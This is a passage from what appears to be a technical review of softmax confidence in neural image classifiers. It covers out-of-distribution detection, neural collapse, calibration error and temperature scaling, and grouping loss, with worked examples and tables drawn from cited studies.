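These experiments also do not show that CANARY would catch inputs from new classes, because every test image belonged to a class the network was trained on. As with the wolf, CANARY would miss a new class whose features overlap with those of a known class, such as the dogs that Li, Lu and colleagues' network could not separate from cats. Shin and Kim suggest adding information from outside the final-layer features, for example from the raw image.

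## Why confidence falls on some unfamiliar inputs and stays high on others

Ordinary training includes no unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't reward a network for being unsure about them, yet softmax confidence usually drops on them. If the drop comes from how the network computes confidence, researchers may be able to predict which unfamiliar inputs will still get high confidence. If the drop has no systematic cause, the benchmark results may depend mostly on which datasets researchers happened to pick.

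### Scaling an input drives confidence towards 1

The best-known argument for distrust is a proof. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives confidence towards 1. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative values with zero. The proof has four steps:

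1. Every ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one linear formula in each.
2. Take an input $x$ and move outwards along $\alpha x$ by increasing $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't re-enter it. Since there are finitely many, the line eventually enters a last region and stays there.
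3. In that region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha s_k + a_k$, with a fixed slope $s_k$ and a fixed constant $a_k$.
4. The class with the largest slope eventually takes the lead, and its lead over every other class keeps growing.

The confidence in that class is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{-\alpha(s_k-s_l)+(a_l-a_k)}}$$

and every term in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows.

The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have the same weights within a region. If they did, the gap between their logits would stay constant. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, and they know of no way to train a network that violates it. The word "almost" excludes inputs for which two classes tie exactly for the largest slope.

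The theorem describes the limit as $\alpha$ grows, but confidence can fall before it approaches that limit. Suppose three classes have logits $2\alpha$, $1.5\alpha + 3$ and $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, the second class has the highest confidence, 0.90. At $\alpha = 6$, the first two classes tie at 0.50. Beyond that, the first class has the highest confidence, which reaches 0.88 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.999 at $\alpha = 20$.

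Temperature scaling doesn't prevent the rise in confidence, because dividing the logits by a constant only delays it. The rise depends on how the network computes its logits as well as on softmax. Hein and colleagues also proved that in radial basis function networks, confidence instead approaches $1/K$ far from the training data. The logits in these networks are sums of terms that fade to zero with distance from each training example, so they are nearly equal when the input is far from all the examples.

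### Images with a fixed range of pixel values

Pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled without limit, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) make this limit central to their defence of softmax confidence in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They ask whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as out-of-distribution (OOD) at all. They also argue that the familiar plots of confidence rising away from the data are misleading because each input is only two numbers. For such inputs, magnification is the obvious way to create an outlier, and the network has almost nothing from which to extract features.

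The proof doesn't apply when inputs are limited to a fixed range, but networks can still give high confidence to unfamiliar inputs within that range. Hein and colleagues scaled random noise until a network gave it 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the scaled noise to valid pixel values, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still got more than 95% confidence, depending on the training data. At a factor of 8.1, clipping would set almost nine in ten values to the maximum, leaving a nearly white image with darker specks. Most systems would not receive such images often.

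They also measured confidence on more ordinary inputs. The table gives the mean confidence of two networks trained on CIFAR-10. The second was also trained on noise images. For each one, the training procedure searched for the nearby variant on which the network was most confident and penalised that confidence.

| Inputs | Ordinary training | Extra training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.948 |
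| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |

With ordinary training, confidence was lower on all three OOD photograph collections than on CIFAR-10. But it was higher on smoothed noise than on CIFAR-100, so it doesn't fall steadily as inputs become stranger. The extra training hardly changed confidence on CIFAR-100 or the classrooms. Confidence probably stays high on those photographs for a different reason than it does on noise.

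Nguyen and colleagues showed in 2015 that evolutionary search can produce fooling images, which people can't recognise but networks classify with high confidence. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that a confidence threshold did not solve the problem.

### Length and direction of the features

Pearce and colleagues explain the usual drop in confidence by looking at the final-layer features $\phi$ as an arrow with a length and a direction. Each class also has an arrow, its row of weights $w_k$ in the last layer. Ignoring the constants $b$, which they found to be small in trained networks, the logit of class $k$ is

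$$z_k = \|w_k\|\,\|\phi\|\cos\theta_k$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is length and $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two arrows. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The length of $\phi$ multiplies every logit by the same factor, so a shorter arrow lowers confidence, just as doubling the logits raised it in the earlier example. Confidence can also rise when a feature arrow turns away from its best-matching class. In an example from Pearce and colleagues, three classes have arrows pointing up, left and right. A feature arrow of length 1 pointing right gets a confidence of 0.67. Tilting it downwards until its cosine with "right" is 0.90 raises confidence to 0.70, because the tilt also turns it away from "up".

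Evenly spread class arrows leave no such empty side. Each pair of arrows has a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, or an angle of 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. Pearce and colleagues proved that with this arrangement a lower best cosine always lowers confidence when there are two or three classes, and approximately so when there are very many. They also showed that, under simplifying assumptions, the arrangement minimises the training loss because it puts tight clusters as far apart as possible. The trained networks they measured came fairly close to this arrangement, although related classes, such as breeds of dog, had arrows nearer to each other.

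One experiment tested whether the arrangement of the class arrows matters by fixing them in various positions and training the rest of the network on three kinds of digit. Accuracy was about 99.5% every time, but confidence separated digits from pictures of clothing well only when the arrows were evenly spread or free to move during training. This is good causal evidence, though the network was small and the task easy.

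Evenly spread class arrows lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs only if those inputs produce features that are short or point between the arrows. Pearce and colleagues argue that this often happens because the network's layers learn to keep the patterns that distinguish the known classes and discard much of the rest. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of those patterns, so its features are short, or contains them in unusual combinations, so its features point between the arrows.

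They checked this on black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels, for which $2^{81}$ images are possible. They generated over 100 million images at random, and the ones with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable traces of digits. In another experiment, deeper networks detected OOD images better than shallower ones even after accuracy had stopped improving, which fits the idea that more layers filter more strongly.

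### A simplified formula

Pearce and colleagues condense the account into one formula. With $L$ for the length of the features and $c$ for the largest cosine,

$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-L\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+c\right)}}$$

For ten classes it gives:

| Length | Largest cosine | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.99 |

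The first row could be a typical familiar input. An unfamiliar input whose feature vector is short and points in an unusual direction has a confidence of 0.66, which most thresholds would catch. But if the vector points in an unusual direction and has full length, confidence stays at 0.99 and the input falls in the top bin. A score based on the angle alone would easily separate 0.6 from 0.9.

The formula sets the length of the class arrows to 1, so it preserves the order of confidences but not their actual values. It also assumes that every class except the predicted one has a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$. This is exactly true only when the features point straight at the predicted class, because the cosines for evenly spread arrows must sum to zero. If the second-best class in the last row had a cosine of 0.5, for example, confidence would be about 0.73 instead of 0.99. Confidence therefore falls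 further when an unusual direction brings the features closer to another class.

### An independent test of the mechanism

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern by comparing a network's outputs with the best prediction it could make if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data, or 0.1 each for ten equally common classes. Across eight datasets of images and text, network outputs tended to move towards this constant prediction as inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data.

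In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested on rotated digits and noisy photographs, the signal from the input shrank in the later layers as the distortion increased. It shrank because a growing share of each feature vector lay outside the main directions that the next layer's weights pick up. The output then came mostly from the constants in each layer, which on their own produced predictions close to the class frequencies.

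Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis limits the length of the input to 1, so it doesn't contradict Hein and colleagues. In very deep ReLU networks, training favours weights that respond strongly along only one direction in each layer. Features that don't align with this direction shrink as they pass through the layers. Kang and colleagues can't prove that the features of unfamiliar inputs will be out of line with it, and they found that adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network, don't follow the pattern.

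The experiments also mostly changed the appearance of known classes rather than introducing new ones. New classes may look so much like the old ones that the signal hardly shrinks. *GEODE* (2026) found that feature lengths in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network overlapped for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, with a gap of 0.32 between them. A training method designed to separate the lengths widened the gap to 1.04. After ordinary training, feature length therefore gives little information about near OOD inputs such as the CIFAR-100 images.

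Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training target so that the constant prediction is safe. In their CIFAR-10 example, a network predicts the reward for each action, which is 1 for choosing the right class, −4 for choosing a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. Without any information about the image, guessing a class has an expected reward of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, so abstaining is best. The network abstained more often as they added noise to the images. An ordinary classifier that always picked its top class did much worse, although a classifier with a confidence threshold would have been a fairer comparison.

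The mechanism also limits one theoretical objection to softmax entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues proved that when an ensemble disagrees enough about an unfamiliar input, its networks must on average have lower entropy there than on some other input. Pearce and colleagues accept that single networks will vary but expect average entropy to rise on unfamiliar inputs. Both can be right because entropy can't go below zero. If the networks are almost certain about a clear familiar digit, their average entropy on a picture of a shoe can't be much lower. The objection therefore applies mainly when the familiar input is itself ambiguous.

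### Where detection fails

Pearce and colleagues then examined why softmax confidence misses OOD inputs. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets, using the other four as OOD inputs, and compared softmax entropy with feature density for each network.

If density catches an input that entropy misses, the input must lie in a region with high confidence but few training examples. They attribute that part of the loss to the softmax. Whatever density also misses, they attribute to feature overlap, where unfamiliar inputs end up with the same features as training inputs. The table gives AUROC in percent and the points lost to each cause:

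| Training data | Softmax entropy | Feature density | Lost to high-confidence regions | Lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The paper gives 0.7 for feature overlap on CIFAR-10, but 100 minus 89.3 is 10.7, and only 10.7 produces the printed mean of 7.4. The original table's caption also identifies softmax saturation as the dominant cause, which contradicts both the text and the table.

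Pearce and colleagues estimated the effect of saturation, the rounding of confidences to exactly 1, by dividing all logits by ten before computing entropy. This made no difference for ResNet-18. For a second set of networks, it improved results by 0.3 points on average and 0.8 at most.

On average, feature overlap contributed more to softmax confidence's failures than high-confidence regions did, which Pearce and colleagues believe goes against common intuition. However, high-confidence regions were the main cause on the two simple grey-scale datasets, while overlap was the main cause on the three datasets of colour photographs. Deployed classifiers probably have more in common with the colour-photograph group.

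The split between the two causes depends on the quality of the density estimate. A poor estimate would miss inputs that the features could reveal, and the method would count those as overlap. Li, Lu and colleagues trained an oracle classifier on labelled examples of both kinds, and it consistently extracted more information from the features than standard scores did, so the 7.4 points may be too high. But Pearce and colleagues tuned the density estimate for the best AUROC, which may have exaggerated how much density improves on entropy. The first loss also includes the effect of ambiguous familiar inputs, which rightly receive low confidence.

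In one example of feature overlap, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots. The network consistently classified handwritten digits as ankle boots, with high confidence, because the digits had the same features as real boots.

According to a related idea, the familiarity hypothesis, networks detect novelty by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. An image that contains the expected patterns along with something new may therefore go undetected. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that methods relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies made of new features that the network doesn't represent well. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, add that small weights in a trained network suppress features that don't help separate the known classes but could help recognise unknown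 ones. Their method, which uses the features before and after this suppression, detected unknown classes better than earlier methods.

### Near-perfect scores from pre-trained networks

Overlap almost disappeared in Pearce and colleagues' second set of networks. For each network, they took an EfficientNet-B1 pre-trained on ImageNet and trained it further on one of five datasets (satellite images, slides of cancer tissue, pets, flowers or bean leaves), again using the other four as OOD inputs. Softmax confidence reached an average AUROC of 99.0%, and feature density reached 100.0% after rounding. They conclude that pre-training teaches a network more varied features, so unfamiliar inputs are less likely to share them.

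The unrelated datasets probably account for much of this success. A satellite image has little in common with a photograph of a cat, so even a crude detector might separate them. The comparison with ResNet-18 also changes the network, the pre-training and the datasets all at once. Measuring how much pre-training contributed would require a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the same five datasets. Pearce and colleagues warn that confidence may be less effective on other kinds of OOD input.

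Pre-trained networks do much worse on harder tests, as Li, Lu and colleagues found with their largest vision transformer. A good score may also reflect earlier exposure. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so the EfficientNet had already been trained on images similar to the pet photographs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that they did not fully check whether their vision transformer's pre-training data overlapped with the OOD categories.

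### Neural collapse

Pearce and colleagues' ideal arrangement closely matches neural collapse, a pattern Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. Late in training, the features of each class gather around a single point. The points for different classes spread out evenly around their common centre and line up with the class arrows. The network then in effect assigns each input to the class whose point is nearest. According to *MahaVar* (2026), much of this geometry appears well before training has fully converged.

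If the account based on length and direction is right, stronger collapse should make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, since it tightens the clusters and widens the gaps between them. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) found that across the layers of one network, OOD detection was better in more collapsed layers, with a correlation of 0.77. But the paper measured detection with energy, not softmax confidence. Later layers also differ from earlier ones in more than their degree of collapse, so the correlation doesn't establish that collapse caused the improvement.

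Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found gaps between the class clusters of their convolutional network, which fits the same account. But scores based on angles captured those gaps better than softmax confidence did. This may be because, under the formula, a drop in cosine from 0.9 to 0.6 hardly lowers confidence at a length of 10.

Other recent work suggests that collapse harms OOD detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a training penalty that forces each class into a compact cluster, made detection worse. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that networks miss simple geometric patterns because collapse concentrates their features in a few directions. Researchers also disagree about what an earlier study by Haas and colleagues showed. Harun and colleagues cite it as evidence that inducing collapse by fixing the length of the features helps detection,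 while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it as evidence that collapse harms detection and that fixing the length partly reverses the harm.

Collapse could plausibly have both effects. It leaves more empty space between the classes, which helps when an unfamiliar input lands there. But it also discards whatever doesn't separate the known classes, which makes an unfamiliar input more likely to land on a cluster. Harun and colleagues found that more collapsed layers were less useful for learning new classes (a correlation of −0.60), so some information about those classes seems to disappear. The balance may depend on how closely the new classes resemble the old ones, but these studies don't show whether it does.

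Some of the information in the features doesn't affect confidence. Suppose a feature vector has length 10 and a cosine of 0.9 with its class vector, which has length 1, so the logit is 9. Adding a component at right angles to every class vector could increase the feature vector's length to 15 and reduce the cosine to 0.6. The logit would still be 9 and the other logits wouldn't change either, so confidence would stay the same even though the features are quite different.

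*CORE* (2026) measured how well this hidden component matched the pattern typical of the predicted class. Familiar inputs matched it better than OOD inputs on all five networks tested. The average cosine differed by 0.27 and 0.33 on two transformers but by only 0.05 to 0.09 on convolutional networks. A second score based on these directions may therefore be more useful on transformers.

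## What the average of a confidence bin hides

Two inputs can have the same softmax confidence but different chances of being classified correctly, because confidence leaves out some of the information in the features. Calibration, the usual check on confidence, compares averages over a bin, so it cannot detect these differences. Correcting those averages may therefore do little to make confidence a better sign of error.

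### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. For a perfectly calibrated network, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions fall in each bin, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may involve very few predictions.

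Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by weighting each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. The following invented example has 1,000 predictions from a two-class network:

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
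|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.0015 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.0090 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.0200 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.0420 |

The ECE is 0.075, and more than half of it comes from the top bin. The maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses, is the largest gap in any single bin, here 0.10.

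### From overconfidence to underconfidence

Guo and colleagues made calibration a central topic in deep learning by comparing old and new networks. LeNet, a small network design from 1998, had an average confidence close to its accuracy on CIFAR-100. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

Their explanation is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower the training loss by raising its confidence in them. During one stage of training on CIFAR-100, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose, so the network was learning to classify better at the expense of accurate probabilities. Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, but did not claim to have established the cause.

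Their remedy was temperature scaling, with the logits divided by a temperature $T$. A value above 1 lowers every confidence, and one below 1 raises it. To choose $T$, one minimises the usual training loss on labelled examples held out from training. The table gives some of their results, using fifteen equal-width bins:

| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
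| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| News articles (20 News) | Averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| News articles (Reuters) | Averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, which learns a full set of weights for recombining the logits, raised the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ResNet to 25.49%, because it had too many parameters for the held-out set.

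Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the predicted class. They trace the method to Cox, who used it in 1958 to test the calibration of two-class predictions. They also describe how it fails when the network makes no errors on the held-out examples: the best-fitting temperature is then zero, which makes every prediction fully confident. A small held-out set could contain no errors by chance, and temperature scaling could then make overconfidence worse.

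Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three network designs from the early 2020s (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), all pretrained on large image collections, tended to be underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 9.4%, so if it was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 77%. Temperature scaling cut its ECE to 1.6%. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its ECE was only 3.8% before temperature scaling and 2.1% after.

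The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes miscalibration as usually overconfidence. Whether a network is overconfident or underconfident probably depends on its training and use. When Hekler and colleagues adapted their networks to four kinds of medical image, the ImageNet pattern did not hold, and the convolutional networks were both more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. They could not separate the effects of architecture, pretraining and regularisation on ImageNet.

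Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks, including satellite images and mammograms. Networks that started from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. From a further comparison, the researchers concluded that the advantage came from pretraining and not from size. A developer therefore can't tell from a network's age or accuracy whether it will be overconfident, and has to measure its calibration on the task at hand.

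### Better calibration without better ranking

Like the stock-market classifier, a classifier that always reports 0.9 confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is zero. But its AUROC for finding errors is 0.5, because its wrong predictions have the same confidence as its correct ones.

Histogram binning, a calibration method, can create such ties because it replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data. In the invented table, all 600 predictions in the top bin would receive a confidence of 0.90. The ECE would fall to zero on those data, but confidence would no longer rank the predictions within the bin.

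Temperature scaling is gentler, but with more than two classes it can still reorder inputs, as doubling the logits did earlier. This is easy to miss because the order of the classes for any one input never changes. When *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as preserving the "ranking of predictions", it means that the predicted class stays the same. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) makes the stronger claim that the ranking of inputs stays the same too, which this three-class example contradicts:

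| Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2.5, −10) | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| (3, 1.5, 1.5) | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The first input has one close rival class and one that is almost impossible, while the second has two moderately close rivals. At low temperatures, confidence depends mostly on the closest rival, so the second input has higher confidence. As the temperature rises, the average gap between the top logit and the rest matters more, and the first input has higher confidence at every temperature above about 1.44.

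*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which the confidence ranking of three images is different at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) says such changes are possible but very rare, because two inputs have exactly equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That argument seems too strong, because a pair changes order whenever one of those temperatures lies between the old and new settings. This doesn't require finely tuned logits for either input.

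Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling changed AUROC, which suggests that it reorders predictions often enough to measure. Enlarging the logits tended to improve the ranking. An underconfident network needs a temperature below 1, which enlarges the logits, so for newer networks the same correction might improve both calibration and ranking. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) also found better error ranking in networks with larger logits, with an AUROC of about 0.84 against 0.82 to 0.83. But those networks were trained with a different objective, so the size of the logits may not explain the difference.

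Calibration and ranking can also move in opposite directions, as with the training methods that Zhu and colleagues tested.

### What a calibrated bin can contain

Suppose a bin holds predictions made with 80% confidence. Half have a 95% chance of being right and half have a 65% chance. Their average is 80%, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated, even though the confidence is off by 15 percentage points for every prediction in it.

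Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, developed a way to measure this kind of variation in real networks. Three quantities are involved:

- $S$ is the confidence.
- $C$ is the average chance of being correct among all predictions with that confidence.
- $Q$ is the chance of being correct for one particular input.

Calibration compares $S$ with $C$. The difference between $C$ and $Q$ is called the grouping loss because it comes from grouping inputs that have the same confidence but different chances of being correct.

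If $Y$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error, the average squared error of the confidence (the Brier score) splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The irreducible loss remains even when every confidence equals the true chance, because a prediction with a 65% chance of being right will sometimes be wrong. In the example, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is the variance of the two chances, $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, and the irreducible loss is 0.1375. The three losses add up to 0.16.

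No correction that uses confidence alone can reduce the grouping loss in this bin, because it would give both halves the same new confidence. Confidence also cannot rank the predictions in the bin, so its AUROC there is 0.5. A second score that perfectly separated the two halves would raise the AUROC within the bin to about 0.73. A system that required a 90% chance of being right could then accept the better half instead of rejecting the whole bin.

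Mixing familiar and unfamiliar inputs can produce an even larger grouping loss. The high-confidence bin of the earlier two-bin table contains 870 in-distribution predictions, 98% of them correct, and 40 OOD predictions, all wrong. The difference in accuracy between these two groups alone contributes a grouping loss of about 0.04, nearly twice as much as in the example with 95% and 65% accuracy.

High accuracy doesn't rule out the problem either. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a calibrated two-class classifier that always picks the more likely class, so no classifier could be more accurate. Yet its confidence is wrong for almost every input, because confidence changes along only one direction in feature space, while the true probability of being correct also varies in a perpendicular direction. Shin and Kim looked for a second score in the same kind of direction, one along which confidence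 stays constant.

### Measuring variation that cannot be observed directly

The difficulty in measuring grouping loss is that $Q$ is unknown. A test set usually contains each input once, with a single label, so a prediction is simply right or wrong. Perez-Lebel and colleagues get around this by comparing groups of similar inputs:

1. Sort the predictions into confidence bins.
2. Within each bin, use half the data to fit a decision tree that divides the final-layer features into regions with different accuracy.
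3. Measure the accuracy of each region on the other half.
4. Calculate how much accuracy varies between regions, then subtract the variation expected from chance and the variation caused by binning.

The result is a lower bound on the grouping loss, because inputs within a region can still have different chances of being correct.

The subtraction for chance matters when regions are small. Suppose every prediction in a bin has an 80% chance of being right, so the true grouping loss is zero. With two regions of five predictions each, random differences in their accuracy would still produce an apparent loss of 0.016 on average. With 50 predictions in each region, it would be 0.0016.

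Binning creates a second source of false variation. A bin combines predictions whose confidences differ, so their chances of being correct would normally differ even if confidence were perfect. The proof follows from the rule that total variance equals the variance within groups plus the variance between their averages:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid \text{bin}) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid S) \mid \text{bin}] + \operatorname{Var}(C \mid \text{bin})$$

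The first term on the right is the original grouping loss within the bin. The second term comes from merging different confidences and can't be negative, so binning can't reduce the total.

Suppose each confidence equals the true chance of being right, and the confidences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The real grouping loss is then zero, but putting all the predictions in a single bin creates an apparent loss of 0.021, almost as large as the real loss of 0.0225 in the 0.8 bin. With bins of width 0.1, the apparent loss falls to 0.0008. To remove the rest, Perez-Lebel and colleagues fit a smooth curve of accuracy against confidence and subtract the curve's variance within each bin.

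In simulations where the true grouping loss was known, the uncorrected estimate was much too high. The corrected estimate stayed below the true value and came close to it when the regions were small enough. The recommended settings are around fifteen bins and about a dozen predictions per region.

### Where grouping loss appears in real networks

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the estimator to 15 vision networks trained on ImageNet. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet images but substantial grouping loss for most networks on the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. Corrupted photographs gave similar results.

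After recalibration, a small ConvNeXt's average confidence on ImageNet-R matched its accuracy in each bin, but the model was strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in another. After looking at the images, Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest that the two regions differed in how realistic the images were or in the type of rendition. A large vision transformer was slightly more accurate than this ConvNeXt and had a lower estimated grouping loss.

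The text experiment showed a similar contrast. The researchers trained the language model BART on five of ten topics to judge whether a question belonged to a stated topic. They found no evidence of grouping loss on those five topics, but they did find it on the other five, both before and after recalibration.

The lack of evidence on familiar inputs is less conclusive than the positive results on unfamiliar ones, because the estimate is only a lower bound and a decision tree may miss the regions that matter. Still, the pattern may help explain why Shin and Kim's second score helped one network more on ImageNet-R. If inputs with equal confidence differ more under shift, a second score can do more to distinguish them.

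### How the choice of bins changes the result

The number and placement of bins also affect the measured calibration error. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2019 that binning can bias this error downward, because opposite errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and are right 88% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the gap between them is zero, although each half is off by ten points.

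Small samples inflate the estimated calibration error. Twenty-five perfectly calibrated predictions with a confidence of 0.9 would show an average gap of about five percentage points between confidence and accuracy by chance. With 2,500 predictions, the gap would be about half a point. Using more bins reduces cancellation within each bin but leaves fewer predictions in each, which increases this bias. Roelofs and colleagues addressed the bias of calibration error estimates in 2022.

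Very small differences in ECE may mean little. The Reuters classifier's ECE rose from 0.85% to 0.91% after temperature scaling, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of bins or test examples may have affected the result.

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recommends equal-count bins, which avoid nearly empty bins at low confidence. In the invented calibration table, five equal-count bins would each hold 200 predictions, so the top bin would split into three. These might have accuracies of 0.98, 0.93 and 0.79, with mean confidences of 0.995, 0.975 and 0.94. They average to the top bin's original accuracy of 0.90 and confidence of 0.97, and the ECE would still be 7.5%. But the split would show that 42 of the 60 confident errors were in the lowest-confidence bin of the three, and only four in the highest.

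Guo and colleagues report ECE with equal-width bins, whereas Hekler and colleagues use equal-count bins, so small differences between their figures may reflect the binning method. Neither method can separate inputs that have exactly the same confidence but different chances of being correct. Roschewitz and colleagues also report the Brier score, which needs no bins, but it combines calibration with accuracy and grouping loss, so a better score doesn't show which of them improved.

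### Calibrating on clean images and testing on changed ones

Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out examples resemble the inputs the network will receive. Ovadia and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that calibration worsens when that assumption fails. Later studies have usually found that confidence rises relative to accuracy as images become more distorted, which makes an overconfident network even more overconfident.

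Hekler and colleagues found a different pattern in the newer, underconfident networks. As corruption became more severe, these networks became less accurate, but their ECE also fell because their confidence rose relative to their accuracy, offsetting some of the initial underconfidence. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, the newer networks' ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points lower than on ordinary ImageNet, while the older networks' ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher.

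Calibrating an underconfident network on clean images removes the margin between its accuracy and its confidence, which can make it overconfident on corrupted images. Suppose a network has 85% accuracy and 75% mean confidence on clean images, and 60% for both on corrupted ones. The fitted temperature will be below 1, which raises confidence on both kinds of image. If mean confidence on the corrupted images rises to 70%, it will exceed accuracy by ten points.

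Temperature scaling also hurt EVA at the two highest levels of corruption, raising its ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points compared with no correction. All the other calibration methods tested made it worse too. ResNet and the older vision transformer still benefited from calibration on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, though less on ImageNet-A, the harder set. Temperature scaling on clean images can therefore help or harm under shift, depending on the network and the severity of the change.

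Even when temperature scaling helps, it may leave most of the calibration error. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), it lowered a small network's class-by-class calibration error on digits from a different source only slightly, from 5.41 to 5.18. The paper's own method, which targets such changes in data source, lowered it to 1.66.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested more realistic changes, such as new hospital scanners, staining methods and geographical locations. For single networks, adding unrelated texture images to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary examples, helped most. Temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as a more complex method designed for distribution shift.

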